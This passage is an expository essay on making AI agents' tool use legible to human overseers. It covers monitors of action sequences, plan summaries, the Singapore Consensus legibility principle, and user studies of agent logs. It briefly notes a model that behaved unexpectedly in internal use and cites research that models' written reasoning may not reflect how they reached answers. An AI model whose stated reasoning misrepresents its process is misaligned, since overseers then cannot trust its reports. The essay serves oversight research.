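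OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that after a long-running model behaved unexpectedly during internal use, the company paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The company wrote that safety requires asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" Goal recognition addresses this question, and a stated goal would give such a monitor something to compare the sequence with.

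An agent's calls can match its stated goal even when that goal is wrong. An assistant that misunderstands a request may state the wrong task and then carry it out efficiently. The formula would make the observer more confident about what the assistant is doing, but only the user can confirm that it is what they wanted.

### What legible tool use could look like

The simplest way for a developer to make an agent's calls easier to interpret is to put revealing calls early when the task allows it, as with the calendar. This order can cause problems, however. The assistant may need to read the message first to know which week to look up, and if it lists the calendar too early, someone else may book the slot before it creates the event.

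The agent could also prefer specific tools to general ones. A call to "create event" is easier to interpret than a script that does the same thing, and a monitor can check the call before it runs. Using specific tools often means more calls and more waiting. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested a related idea with Pista, an agent that divides its work into steps users can inspect and change. In a study with 16 people, users caught errors that a review at the end would have missed. Being able to intervene may have helped them as much as seeing the steps.

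Avoiding unnecessary calls would also help, since each one could mislead an observer about the agent's goal. But an agent often has to look around before it knows what is relevant, so a strict limit on extra calls could make its work worse. It may be better for the agent to explain briefly why it is opening an unexpected file.

An agent should not repeat or add calls with side effects just to signal its goal. MacNally and colleagues want their planner to use actions as a vocabulary, "rather than for their true effects". A simulated robot can lift a block and put it back without harm, but an office assistant that creates an event twice may send everyone two invitations, and deleting one event sends a cancellation. Even a lookup can mark a message as read, incur a fee or put private information the agent doesn't need into its context.

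A planner for software agents could therefore choose only among plans whose calls the task needs, and the agent could state in words whatever those calls don't show about its goal. The risk label in Babu and Shukla's tool contracts could help the planner identify calls it must never add just to signal the goal. The label would have to be accurate, and someone would have to decide whether reading a private file counts as a risk.

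### Legibility in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and legibility is one of them. The report distinguishes legibility from auditability. An agent is auditable if people can reconstruct what it did, and legible if they can understand it.

Under the principle, developers should combine plan summaries, tool-use records and signs of whether the agent followed its rules into one coherent account of each stage. Organisations that deploy agents should choose which consequential decisions to flag to users as they happen. For agents that share a task, the report recommends common conventions for explaining their actions to each other and to people. It also cites research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

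The Consensus principle concerns how well people understand an agent's decisions, including after an incident, while legible planning concerns how early the agent's actions reveal its goal. An assistant that searches the mail first and provides a clear summary could satisfy the principle, although its first call reveals nothing about its goal. If it lists the calendar first but leaves only a raw log, its plan is more legible in the planning sense, but a user may not understand what the assistant did.

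Two papers give reasons to improve the record itself. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 42.1% of survey respondents said they sometimes read less of an agent's reasoning or skip it because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much information. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that ordinary logs list events in order without relating them to what the user delegated, so users have to work out the connection themselves.

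Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models could identify the decision in a coding session that needed the user's attention. They took 100 real sessions in which a user had objected to something, removed the objection and everything after it, and gave the rest to eight models. Grouping each request with the actions and responses that followed it improved the scores of seven models, but the best score was only 0.52 out of 1.

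A clearer presentation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface designed to help people find an agent's errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. Dragan's legibility score avoids confusing confidence with accuracy because it counts only the probability given to the true goal. A test of plan summaries could do the same by checking whether readers identify the agent's actual task and notice when its calls don't fit.
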